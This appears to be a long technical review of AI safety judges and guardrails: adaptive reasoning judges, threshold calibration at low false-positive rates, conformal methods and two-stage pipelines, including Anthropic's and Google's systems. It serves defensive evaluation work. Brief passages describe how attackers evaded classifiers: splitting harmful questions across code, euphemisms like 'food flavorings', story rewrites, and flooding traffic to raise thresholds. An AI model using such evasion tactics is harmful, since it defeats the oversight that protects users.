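In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide when to reason. The judge receives a text and a list of policies. For each policy, it predicts whether the case is easy or hard, writes out reasoning only if it predicts a hard case, and gives a verdict.

After teaching the format with examples, Kazemi Rad and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. Whenever the judge reasoned, they also sampled its verdict on the same case without reasoning. The reward depended on both:

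| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A right verdict without reasoning earned +1.0, so needless reasoning on an easy case lowered the reward by 0.2. Another language model rated the reasoning, and good reasoning could raise the reward by up to half, but only where the judge had needed to reason. A separate penalty discouraged the judge from skipping hard cases. This reward works even when the judge's probabilities are saturated, because it compares only verdicts.

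The main version of AdaGuard has Gemma4-E4B as its underlying model. The table compares its three modes:

| Mode | F1, all tests | F1, unseen policies | Time per input | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.64 s | 116 |
| Always reasons | 89.7 | 88.2 | 11.55 s | 1,069 |
| Decides for itself | 90.3 | 88.2 | 7.45 s | 669 |

When the reward didn't depend on what the judge would have answered without reasoning, the judge soon used reasoning for nearly every policy. With the full reward, it used reasoning for 37% of policies and was about as accurate.

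Late in training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the judge used it and reversed a correct one in about 17%. The net gain is small, but reasoning changed about 40% of these verdicts, so on hard cases it does more than justify a decision already made, though random sampling may account for some of the changes.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues evaluated only AdaGuard's verdicts, so its recall at a strict false-positive limit is unknown. AdaGuard reasons before some verdicts and not others, which would make a threshold harder to set. Suppose it correctly flags an obvious request for bomb instructions without reasoning, with a score of 0.97, and wrongly flags a scene from a novel after reasoning, with a score of 0.999. Any single threshold high enough to let the scene through would also miss the bomb request. An operator could set one threshold for verdicts with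 reasoning and another for those without, and divide the permitted false positives between them.

### Giving the verdict first

A judge can also give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. The score then comes from a token before the explanation, so the explanation can't push it towards 0 or 1. *Protect* (2025) compares four versions of its set of judges for businesses, one of which uses this format.

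*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a judge whose first token names a category of risk. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the judge flags the text only if the probability of the category it names reaches that threshold. If the judge gives two harmful categories a probability of 0.45 each, thresholds of 0.5 miss the text even though the total probability of harm is 0.9. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful categories would avoid this.

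*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, presents a judge for text and images. In its hybrid mode, the judge first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and stops if the probability of that word is high enough. Otherwise it checks the policy rule by rule and gives a final answer. The first word can bias what follows because the later reasoning may simply justify it, so the SingGuard team excluded that word from the reinforcement-learning updates.

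Low confidence is a reasonable signal for when a judge should reason, if the aim is to reduce overall errors. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that when ResponseGuard set aside the least confident half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a stricter signal for a model that compares two answers. The model reasons only if the two verdict tokens have similar probabilities and other tokens take a noticeable share of the probability.

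Both signals select the wrong inputs for an operator with a strict limit on false positives. If the threshold is 0.98, every false alarm has a score above 0.98, so a judge that reasons only when it is unsure will never reconsider it. Reasoning about inputs just above the threshold would be more useful.

No one has published recall at 1% false positives for any of these verdict-first judges, but the best available evidence favours the design. Even the judge that Chegini and colleagues had fine-tuned to reason gave a far better score with its reasoning switched off. An operator who already runs a judge fine-tuned to reason can take its score with reasoning off, then switch reasoning on only for the texts it flags.

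Reviewers should treat that later reasoning with some caution, because a judge that has already given its verdict may justify a mistaken flag as fluently as a correct one. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) goes further and removes the need for written reasoning. Its judge, LR-Guard, learns from ARBITER to compare a harmless and a harmful reading in its internal states, and writes an explanation only on request. These explanations are close to ARBITER's, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89. That similarity doesn't show whether they describe how LR-Guard reached its verdict, or whether internal reasoning makes the score any less extreme than written reasoning.

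## How is a threshold set and checked at a very low false-positive rate?

An operator with a graded score must choose the value at which the system starts flagging. Default thresholds rarely meet a strict false-positive limit. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark of software that detects AI-written text, found that neural detectors at their default thresholds often flagged more than 10% of human-written texts and never fewer than 1%. It recommends setting the threshold on human-written texts like those the detector will face. Safety judges likewise need thresholds set on a sample of the service's own harmless traffic.

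### The procedure

1. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the model version, the prompt, the policy and any averaging over runs.
2. Collect harmless inputs from the traffic the judge will serve, leaving out any that developers used to train or tune it.
3. Score these inputs and sort them from highest to lowest.
4. Place the threshold so that only the permitted share scores at or above it. With 10,000 inputs and a limit of 0.1%, this means just above the 11th-highest score.
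5. Count the false positives at that threshold on a separate set of harmless inputs, preferably more recent ones, and measure recall on harmful inputs.

Harmful inputs play no part in choosing the threshold. They only show whether the judge catches enough at that threshold to be worth using.

Step 4 is slightly too lenient, because the highest scores in a sample can by chance be lower than is typical of the traffic. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that at most 5% of its harmless points were flagged. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

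Their remedy is to allow fewer flags in the sample. Suppose a threshold flags m of n harmless inputs. The chance that its true false-positive rate is nevertheless above f is at most

Σ C(n, j) × fʲ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to m

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n. The operator takes the largest m that keeps this sum at or below 5%. For a limit of 1%, that gives:

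| Harmless inputs | 1% of the sample | Flags allowed for 95% confidence | Average true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.84% |

A larger sample of harmless inputs lets the operator set a threshold with a false-positive rate closer to the permitted limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the sample also has a minimum size, below which even a threshold above every score in the sample can't assure that the rate is within the limit. For 95% confidence, the minimum is 299 harmless inputs for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

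### How many harmless inputs does a test need?

Suppose the judge flags none of the n harmless inputs in the separate test. If its actual false-positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 5% when f is about 3/n. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the operator needs about 6,000 harmless inputs if the judge flags none of them, about 9,500 if it flags one, and about 15,500 if it flags three.

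Estimating the rate takes much more data than showing that it is below a limit. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). Setting this equal to a fifth of f and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − f) / f ≈ 96 × (1 − f) / f

The number of harmless inputs, n, is about 96,000 for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 960,000 for a rate of 0.01%. In both cases the judge would make about 96 false positives, and the precision of the estimate depends on that count. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) gives the example of a 0.1% rate measured on 10,000 harmless inputs, which is based on only 10 false positives. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

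These formulas assume independent inputs. If 6,000 messages come from 60 users who each repeat much the same request, the sample may provide little more information than 60 independent messages.

### How few items decide a benchmark result

Common safety benchmarks are too small for this kind of test. The next table combines benchmark sizes from Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) with the shares of harmless items that they report or that published results imply:

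| Benchmark | Harmless inputs | False positives allowed at 1% | Allowed at 0.1% | Upper bound on the rate if none are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafety prompts | 127 | 1 | 0 | 2.4% |
| HarmBench responses | 200 | 2 | 0 | 1.5% |
| XSTest responses | 368 | 3 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 419 | 4 | 0 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | about 1,160 | 11 | 1 | 0.26% |
| BeaverTails | 1,287 | 12 | 1 | 0.23% |
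| WildGuard responses | 1,407 | 14 | 1 | 0.21% |
| SafeRLHF | 2,678 | 26 | 2 | 0.11% |

None of these benchmarks can show that a judge's false-positive rate is as low as 0.1%, even if the judge flags no harmless items. Results at 1% are also uncertain. A judge that flags 3 of XSTest's 368 harmless responses could have a true false-positive rate on such responses from about 0.2% to 2.4%.

One or two harmless prompts can substantially change the recall measured at a very low false-positive rate. The fine-tuned reasoning judge that Chegini and colleagues tested on the AegisSafety prompts had a recall of 22.4% at a 1% false-positive limit, 56.0% at 3% and 73.7% at 5%. The benchmark has 127 harmless prompts, so those limits allow one, three and six false positives. Removing two of the three highest-scoring harmless prompts would have raised recall at the 1% limit from 22.4% to 56.0%.

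Published results are also optimistic because researchers usually choose a new threshold for each benchmark, using that benchmark's own labels, while an operator has to choose one threshold in advance. For HaloGuard 2.0, a judge that scores a chatbot's answer token by token as it appears, Lenin and colleagues found that separate thresholds for six benchmarks inflated the average F1 by about three points. They used a single rule instead, which scored 83.6 on the data used to choose it and 83.3 on held-out halves. Using one rule for every benchmark mattered more here than holding out data, though F1 depends much less on a few items than recall at a 1% false-positive rate does.

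### Wrong labels at the top of the ranking

In the earlier example, mislabelling 20 harmful texts as harmless halved a perfect judge's measured recall. On BeaverTails, 13 such texts, or 1% of the harmless labels, would use up the whole false-positive allowance. A harmless text labelled harmful affects the result less, because it doesn't move the threshold and lowers measured recall only slightly.

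Labels are wrong or disputed often enough to matter at a very low false-positive rate. *Protect* used a larger model to recheck its data, and that model disagreed with about 21% of the original labels. Most of the changes were to harmless items marked as violations, which is the less damaging kind of error. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to relabel 32,460 items from nine datasets. All three agreed on 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%). That share overstates the disagreement about whether items were safe, because the models also had to agree on the categories of harm.

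*GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual check of a fast classifier's mistakes and concludes that its true false-positive rate is lower than measured, because a substantial share of the mistakes came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. This is plausible, but rereading only one judge's mistakes can only improve that judge's results. A fairer check would collect the texts labelled harmless that each judge in the comparison scored highest, and have reviewers recheck the labels without knowing which judge flagged which text. About 30 texts per judge would be enough for a 1% false-positive limit on BeaverTails.

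### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction turns the same ranking into a number for each new input, called a p-value. The operator scores n harmless inputs, known as the calibration set, and computes:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the score of x) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 harmless calibration inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. With a 1% limit, the system flags every input whose p-value is 1% or less. A low p-value means few harmless inputs score that high. It is not the probability that the input is harmless, which also depends on how common harmful inputs are.

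A new harmless input is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of being flagged if it and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and only the top ten give a p-value of 1% or less. The guarantee holds for any judge, however inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it does not cover recall.

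The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set, since it could be an unlucky one. With 999 calibration inputs and no ties, the true false-positive rate averages 1%, but 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and about 46% give one above 1%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Tong and colleagues' rule does the same for a single limit.

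With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-positive limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 inputs and a limit of 0.01% at least 9,999. Bista and colleagues tested calibration sets of different sizes with a BERT model they fine-tuned to detect phishing. At a 1% limit, the model's false-positive rate averaged 0.6% for every size, but the standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 calibration emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and having humans review all inputs until the operator has that many.

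### ConformalGuard's comparison of four methods

ConformalGuard, the system that Bista and colleagues built, uses these p-values. They compared it with three other ways of setting a threshold for a 1% limit: using the raw scores, applying temperature scaling first, and applying isotonic regression first. Those three methods chose the threshold on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, while the conformal method used a separate set of 2,000. All four were then tested on the same 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails:

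| Judge | Method | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw scores or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Raw scores, temperature scaling or isotonic regression | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Raw scores, temperature scaling or isotonic regression | 1.5% | 88.7% |
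| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Only the conformal method met the limit for all three judges. For Claude, it cut false positives by four fifths and lowered recall by about six points. For GPT-4o, it lowered recall by 32 points, and Bista and colleagues would not use that judge at a 1% limit.

Tied scores probably explain Claude's 4.0%. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so many emails share the score at the 99th percentile. If the software flagged every email at or above that score, it flagged all of the tied emails, including those beyond the permitted 1%. Chance can't explain the result, because a threshold that flagged at most 17 of the 1,705 validation emails would be very unlikely to flag 156 of the 3,911 test emails if both sets came from the same mix. Ties could also explain GPT-4o's 1.5%.

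The conformal formula avoids this by treating every calibration score that ties with the new input's score as if it were higher. Suppose 2 of the 2,000 calibration emails have GPT-4o's top scores and another 28 share the next score down. Every new email with that next score gets a p-value of 31/2,001, or 1.5%, which is too high for it to be flagged. The threshold therefore has to move above the whole group. This caused the loss of recall in the test, where the group held 32% of the unwanted emails and only 1.4% of the legitimate ones.

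If ties are the cause, an operator could match the conformal result without p-values by counting the validation emails flagged at each of Claude's 11 scores and choosing the lowest score that meets the limit. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't change the ranking and that a well-chosen raw threshold can give the same decisions. Randomly breaking ties raised GPT-4o's recall but made 17.2% of its decisions depend on chance.

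The method made little difference with BERT, which produces few tied scores. If 2% of emails were unwanted, it would reduce false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, but only because its threshold was slightly stricter.

### Setting the threshold on unlabelled traffic

Collecting thousands of inputs that are certainly harmless is slow, and a hand-picked set may not resemble real traffic. When harm is rare enough, the operator can use a random sample of traffic without labelling it. The share of traffic that the judge flags is pr + (1 − p)f, as in the earlier discussion of prevalence, so it is a weighted average of recall r and the false-positive rate f. As long as the judge flags harmful inputs more often than harmless ones, f must be below that share. A threshold that flags 0.1% of all traffic therefore keeps the false-positive rate below 0.1%, apart from sampling error. The table shows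 how far below, for a judge that catches 80% of harmful messages at that threshold:

| Prevalence | False-positive rate when 0.1% of traffic is flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.099% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.092% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.060% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.020% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the unlabelled sample is almost as good as a clean one. At 1 in 1,000, the threshold is much stricter than it needs to be, and the judge misses harmful messages that it could have caught within the limit. The method bounds the false-positive rate and the number of flags but does not measure recall.

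Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a similar result for conformal p-values. Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful inputs, and the share of the harmful ones above the threshold averages r. For a limit α, the chance of flagging a new harmless input is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (r − α)

The false-positive rate stays within the limit whenever r is greater than α, as it should be for any useful judge. In experiments on nine datasets, contamination consistently made the thresholds too strict, which could reduce recall substantially.

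Bashari and colleagues show that trying to fix this by deleting the highest-scoring inputs from the sample can push the false-positive rate above the limit. Deleting them all assumes that they are harmful, but some are harmless. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label only the highest-scoring inputs and remove those that are in fact harmful. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) uses a statistical correction to account for label errors in Tong and colleagues' rule, and the resulting threshold is never stricter than under the original rule.

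A reviewer can set the threshold by labelling only the highest-scoring messages. Suppose an operator scores 100,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, and wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. Tong and colleagues' formula allows 83 harmless messages above the threshold. If 40 of the harmful messages also score that high, the reviewer has to read only about 123 messages, starting with the highest score, to find the threshold. In the separate test, the judge has to score 96,000 messages to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but people only have to read the hundred or so that it flags.

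Attackers can exploit a threshold set on raw traffic. If a service with 10 million messages a day flags the top-scoring 0.1%, someone who sends 10,000 blatantly harmful messages can account for all the flags. The next threshold will then be higher and let through harmful requests that are worded more carefully. Limiting how many messages each account can contribute to the sample used to set the threshold makes this harder, as does removing the harmful messages that reviewers find.

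### When the traffic or the judge changes

A threshold becomes less reliable as later traffic differs more from the sample used to set it. If the harmless traffic changes, Bista and colleagues' guarantee weakens from α to α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs between the old and new traffic. With α at 0.1% and ε at 1%, the bound on the false-positive rate rises to 1.1%, eleven times the original limit. In a less extreme but realistic case, people from a new profession make up 1% of traffic and the judge flags 20% of their harmless messages. The overall false-positive rate then triples from 0.1% to 0.3%.

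Differences this large between groups do occur. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% on the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. In *DACTYL* (2025), a detector of AI-written text with thresholds set on one collection flagged more than 90% of the human-written texts in another. Bista and colleagues saw smaller shifts when they set thresholds on legitimate emails from one archive and tested them on another. With a 1% limit on false positives, BERT's rate reached 2.1% in one direction and GPT-4o's reached 1.7% in the other, while Claude's stayed below 1% in both.

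*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (November 2026) studies a guardrail that compares texts by similarity to detect AI agents that pass on malicious instructions by copying text from earlier emails. For each of two OpenAI models, the study used 192 legitimate replies written by that model to set a threshold just above the fourth-highest score. At most 3 of the 192 replies, or 1.6%, could therefore trigger an alarm. None did, so the four highest scores must have been tied.

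On 192 new legitimate replies per model, the guardrail raised 15 false alarms for GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 for GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). The stricter threshold had also reduced the harmful outputs caught from 11 to 1 of Luna's 19. The new replies used different request templates and different formats for the source emails, so the experiment can't show which change caused the false alarms. An earlier run in which calibration and test replies shared templates had no false alarms at the calibrated threshold.

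Each set of 192 replies also came from only 24 request templates, with eight source emails each. If replies to the same template tend to get similar scores, zero alarms in 192 replies is closer to zero alarms in 24 independent replies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Chance could then partly explain Luna's 7.8%, but not Sol's 35.9%. Half of the replies were quotations or reused templates, which resemble their sources, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary email.

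A new language creates the same problem for a safety judge. The operator can set a separate threshold for each language, but each threshold then needs its own sample of at least 2,995 harmless inputs to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is within a 0.1% limit. Until a language has that many, people can review its flags before the system acts on them.

The operator has to repeat the whole procedure whenever the model version or the prompt changes. Bista and colleagues recommend a fresh calibration set each time. The operator should still keep the old inputs, because scoring them with the new model shows how much the model has changed, and scoring new inputs with the old model shows how much the traffic has changed. A new policy also requires new labels, since some texts that used to be harmless may now break the rules.

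### Monitoring and resetting

The share of traffic that the judge flags is the easiest warning sign to track, because it needs no labels. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a service with 10 million messages a day should have about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 100 if messages are independent, so 10,500 flags in a day would be unusual. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 messages a day should have about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of 10, so its operator could reliably detect only an increase of 30% or more in one day. Real traffic also varies with the day of the week and the news, so the operator should also compare each day with earlier weeks.

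A rise in flags can come from more false alarms or from more misuse, and reading a random sample of flagged messages shows which. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate is almost exactly the flag rate times the share of flagged messages that are harmless. Suppose the flag rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, and 92% of flagged messages were harmless before the rise. If 94% are harmless now, the false-positive rate has risen from 0.092% to 0.141%, and the threshold needs resetting. If only 61% are harmless, the false-positive rate is still about 0.092%, and the extra flags are real misuse. A sample of 200 flagged messages is enough to distinguish these cases.

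A fall in recall is harder to see. In the example where 92% of flagged messages are harmless, the judge could stop catching any harmful messages and the flag rate would drop by only 8%. The operator therefore needs to score a separate set of harmful texts each time the threshold is reset, and to add new kinds of attack to the set as they appear.

Resetting the threshold automatically, so that the judge always flags 0.1% of traffic, would hide these changes. A wave of misuse would raise the threshold just when the judge should be flagging more. It is safer to reset the threshold after a known change, or when a review of flagged items shows that the false-positive rate has passed its limit. Bista and colleagues add that monitoring can detect a change but can't restore the guarantee, so the operator may have to fall back on human review until a new calibration set is ready.

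Frequent resets also raise the chance of exceeding the false-positive limit at least once. If each month's threshold is set on a new sample and has a 5% chance of producing a rate above the limit, the chance that at least one does so during the year is 46%. An operator who wants 95% confidence for the whole year needs about 99.6% confidence for each reset, which requires a larger sample or a stricter threshold.

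## How are fast classifiers and reasoning judges combined in production?

An operator can combine a fast classifier with a slower judge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described systems in which a judge that uses little compute scores all traffic and escalates a small share of it to one that uses more. The second judge can clear many of the first one's false alarms, but it can also dismiss real violations.

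### How two stages change the error rates

Suppose the first stage escalates a share r₁ of harmful inputs and f₁ of harmless ones, and the system can flag only what the first stage escalates. Among the escalated inputs, the second stage flags a share r₂ of the harmful ones and f₂ of the harmless ones. For the whole system:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The combined system's recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, because the second judge never receives the harmful inputs that the first one let through. The first stage therefore needs a loose threshold, so that it flags more of them.

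The rate f₂ applies to escalated harmless inputs, which are the ones that look most suspicious. It equals the second judge's false-positive rate on all harmless traffic only if the two judges' errors on harmless inputs are independent.

Take the service with 10 million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The first stage escalates 95% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones, or 950 and about 500,000. The second judge catches 80% of the escalated harmful messages, which is 760. Run on all traffic, it would wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, or about 100,000. The outcome depends on how many of those 100,000 the first stage also escalates:

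| Share of the second judge's false positives that the first stage escalates | f₂ | Combined false-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 1% | 0.05% | 5,000 | 13% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.2% | 20,000 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 50,000 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 1% | 100,000 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the first stage saves computation but prevents none of the second judge's false alarms. For harmful messages, it helps if both judges miss the same ones. If the second judge would catch 80% of all harmful messages, combined recall is 76% when the judges' misses are independent, but 80% when the second judge would also have missed every harmful message the first one missed.

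A two-stage system also lets the operator control false positives through the first stage's threshold when the reasoning judge's scores are saturated. The fine-tuned reasoning judge that Chegini and colleagues tested flagged 15.3% of harmless benchmark texts by default. If it flagged the same share of escalated harmless inputs, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.77% with a first stage that escalated 5% of harmless inputs, and 0.08% with one that escalated 0.5%. The stricter setting would also escalate fewer harmful inputs, which would lower the maximum recall of the combined system.

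The average time per input is the first judge's time plus the reasoning judge's time multiplied by the share of inputs escalated. At the speeds that *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports for ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, a system that escalates 5% of inputs takes an average of 0.57 seconds per input. That is about one-eighteenth of the time needed to run the reasoning judge on everything, though the reasoning judge still accounts for nearly 90% of the 0.57 seconds. Testing is faster too. Estimating a combined false-positive rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000 harmless inputs, but the reasoning judge has to read only the roughly 4,800 that the first judge escalates.

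### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past both by hiding a harmful question in pieces across a computer program, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. Anthropic therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The exchange classifier allowed fewer than half as many serious breaches per attack attempt but used 50% more computation.

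*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic then cut the cost. The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the model's internal activations while the model writes its answer, and updates its score at every token.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange.
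3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the sum is high enough.

Suppose the system refuses when the weighted sum is above 0. If the probe gives +1 and the classifier −3, the sum is −0.8 and the answer continues. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier −3, the sum is +0.85 and the system refuses. A low classifier score can therefore prevent a refusal when the probe's score is mildly positive, but not when it is strongly positive.

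The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training the probe is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. An exchange that ends with weapon instructions may start with a harmless question, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score that question as harmful. Anthropic's training loss gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the harmless opening adds little to the loss. A brief high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot, which is appropriate because a single flag would stop the answer. The researchers also average the logits over 16 tokens so that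 one odd token can't trigger a flag.

They compared four designs:

| Design | Computation (earlier design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

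The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

The breach rates are less certain than they look, because the final system's rate is based on a single breach in about 198,000 attempts. If that system had been as weak as the rebuilt earlier design, attackers would still have found at most one breach about 12% of the time. Attackers found four attacks on the rebuilt earlier design that worked on all eight test questions but none on the final system, which is better evidence that the final system is harder to breach.

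### What the 0.05% refusal rate measures

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. The system would have refused 0.05% of all Sonnet 4.5 queries. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the system would have refused roughly one in 110 escalated queries.

Anthropic contrasts this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, a drop of 87%. The comparison overstates what the new design achieved, because much of the drop probably comes from the choice of threshold. When the researchers rebuilt the earlier design and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. The final system refuses about a third fewer than that, but more than either of the two designs in between.

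Anthropic also describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries, so it includes correct refusals of harmful ones. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 80% of them, correct refusals would make up 0.008% of traffic and the false-positive rate would be about 0.042%. If one query in 2,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, every refusal would be correct. The 0.05% is therefore only an upper limit on the false-positive rate, as is any flag rate on unlabelled traffic, and it does not measure recall.

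The average also does not show differences between users. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a similar probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than external classifiers did.

The refusal rates of the two middle designs suggest that the stages share many of their errors. The researchers set both the exchange classifier and the larger classifier in the two-classifier design to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone. On production traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the two-classifier design refused 0.036%, even though the latter's first stage escalated only about 10% of traffic. If most refusals were mistakes and the two stages' errors were independent, the two-classifier design should have refused about a tenth as many queries as the exchange classifier. The comparison is rough, because the classifiers came from different versions of Haiku and some refusals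 were correct, but the result fits the bottom rows of the table of shared errors better than the top row.

A probe and a classifier might share fewer errors than two classifiers do. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. This lower correlation explains why combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks, but it doesn't show that the two make different mistakes on harmless traffic, which would lower the false-positive rate.

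### Google's two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Its probe has two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model, whose verdict is final.

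They tested the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, on nine kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | false positives | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | false positives | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | false positives | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | false positives | 11.5% | 19.7% |
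| Attacks, short | misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash, the language model. Kramár and colleagues compare systems by a weighted average of their errors, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. Combining the two gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost, which corresponds to consulting Flash on roughly 2% of prompts if those prompts are of average length. A setting that consulted Flash 8% of the time also had a lower error than either judge alone. The error bars are wide and mostly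 overlap, so the evidence for the cost saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

Google's rule leaves a minimum false-positive rate that the language model can't reduce:

false-positive rate = share of harmless prompts above the upper threshold + share in the middle band × the language model's false-positive rate there

Suppose the probe puts 0.2% of harmless prompts above the upper threshold and 8% in the middle band, and the language model flags 1% of those in the band. The combined false-positive rate is 0.2% + 0.08% = 0.28%, and even a perfect language model would only reduce it to 0.2%. An operator with a limit of 0.1% could remove the upper threshold and have the language model check those prompts too. This would send only about 0.2% more of the traffic to the language model, but it could then dismiss attacks that the probe had correctly flagged with high confidence.

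The lower threshold limits recall, so the probe has to work on every kind of traffic, including long prompts, which are difficult. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. Another probe used only the highest-scoring tokens and missed none, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the probe in the table averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

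### Passing on the least confident half

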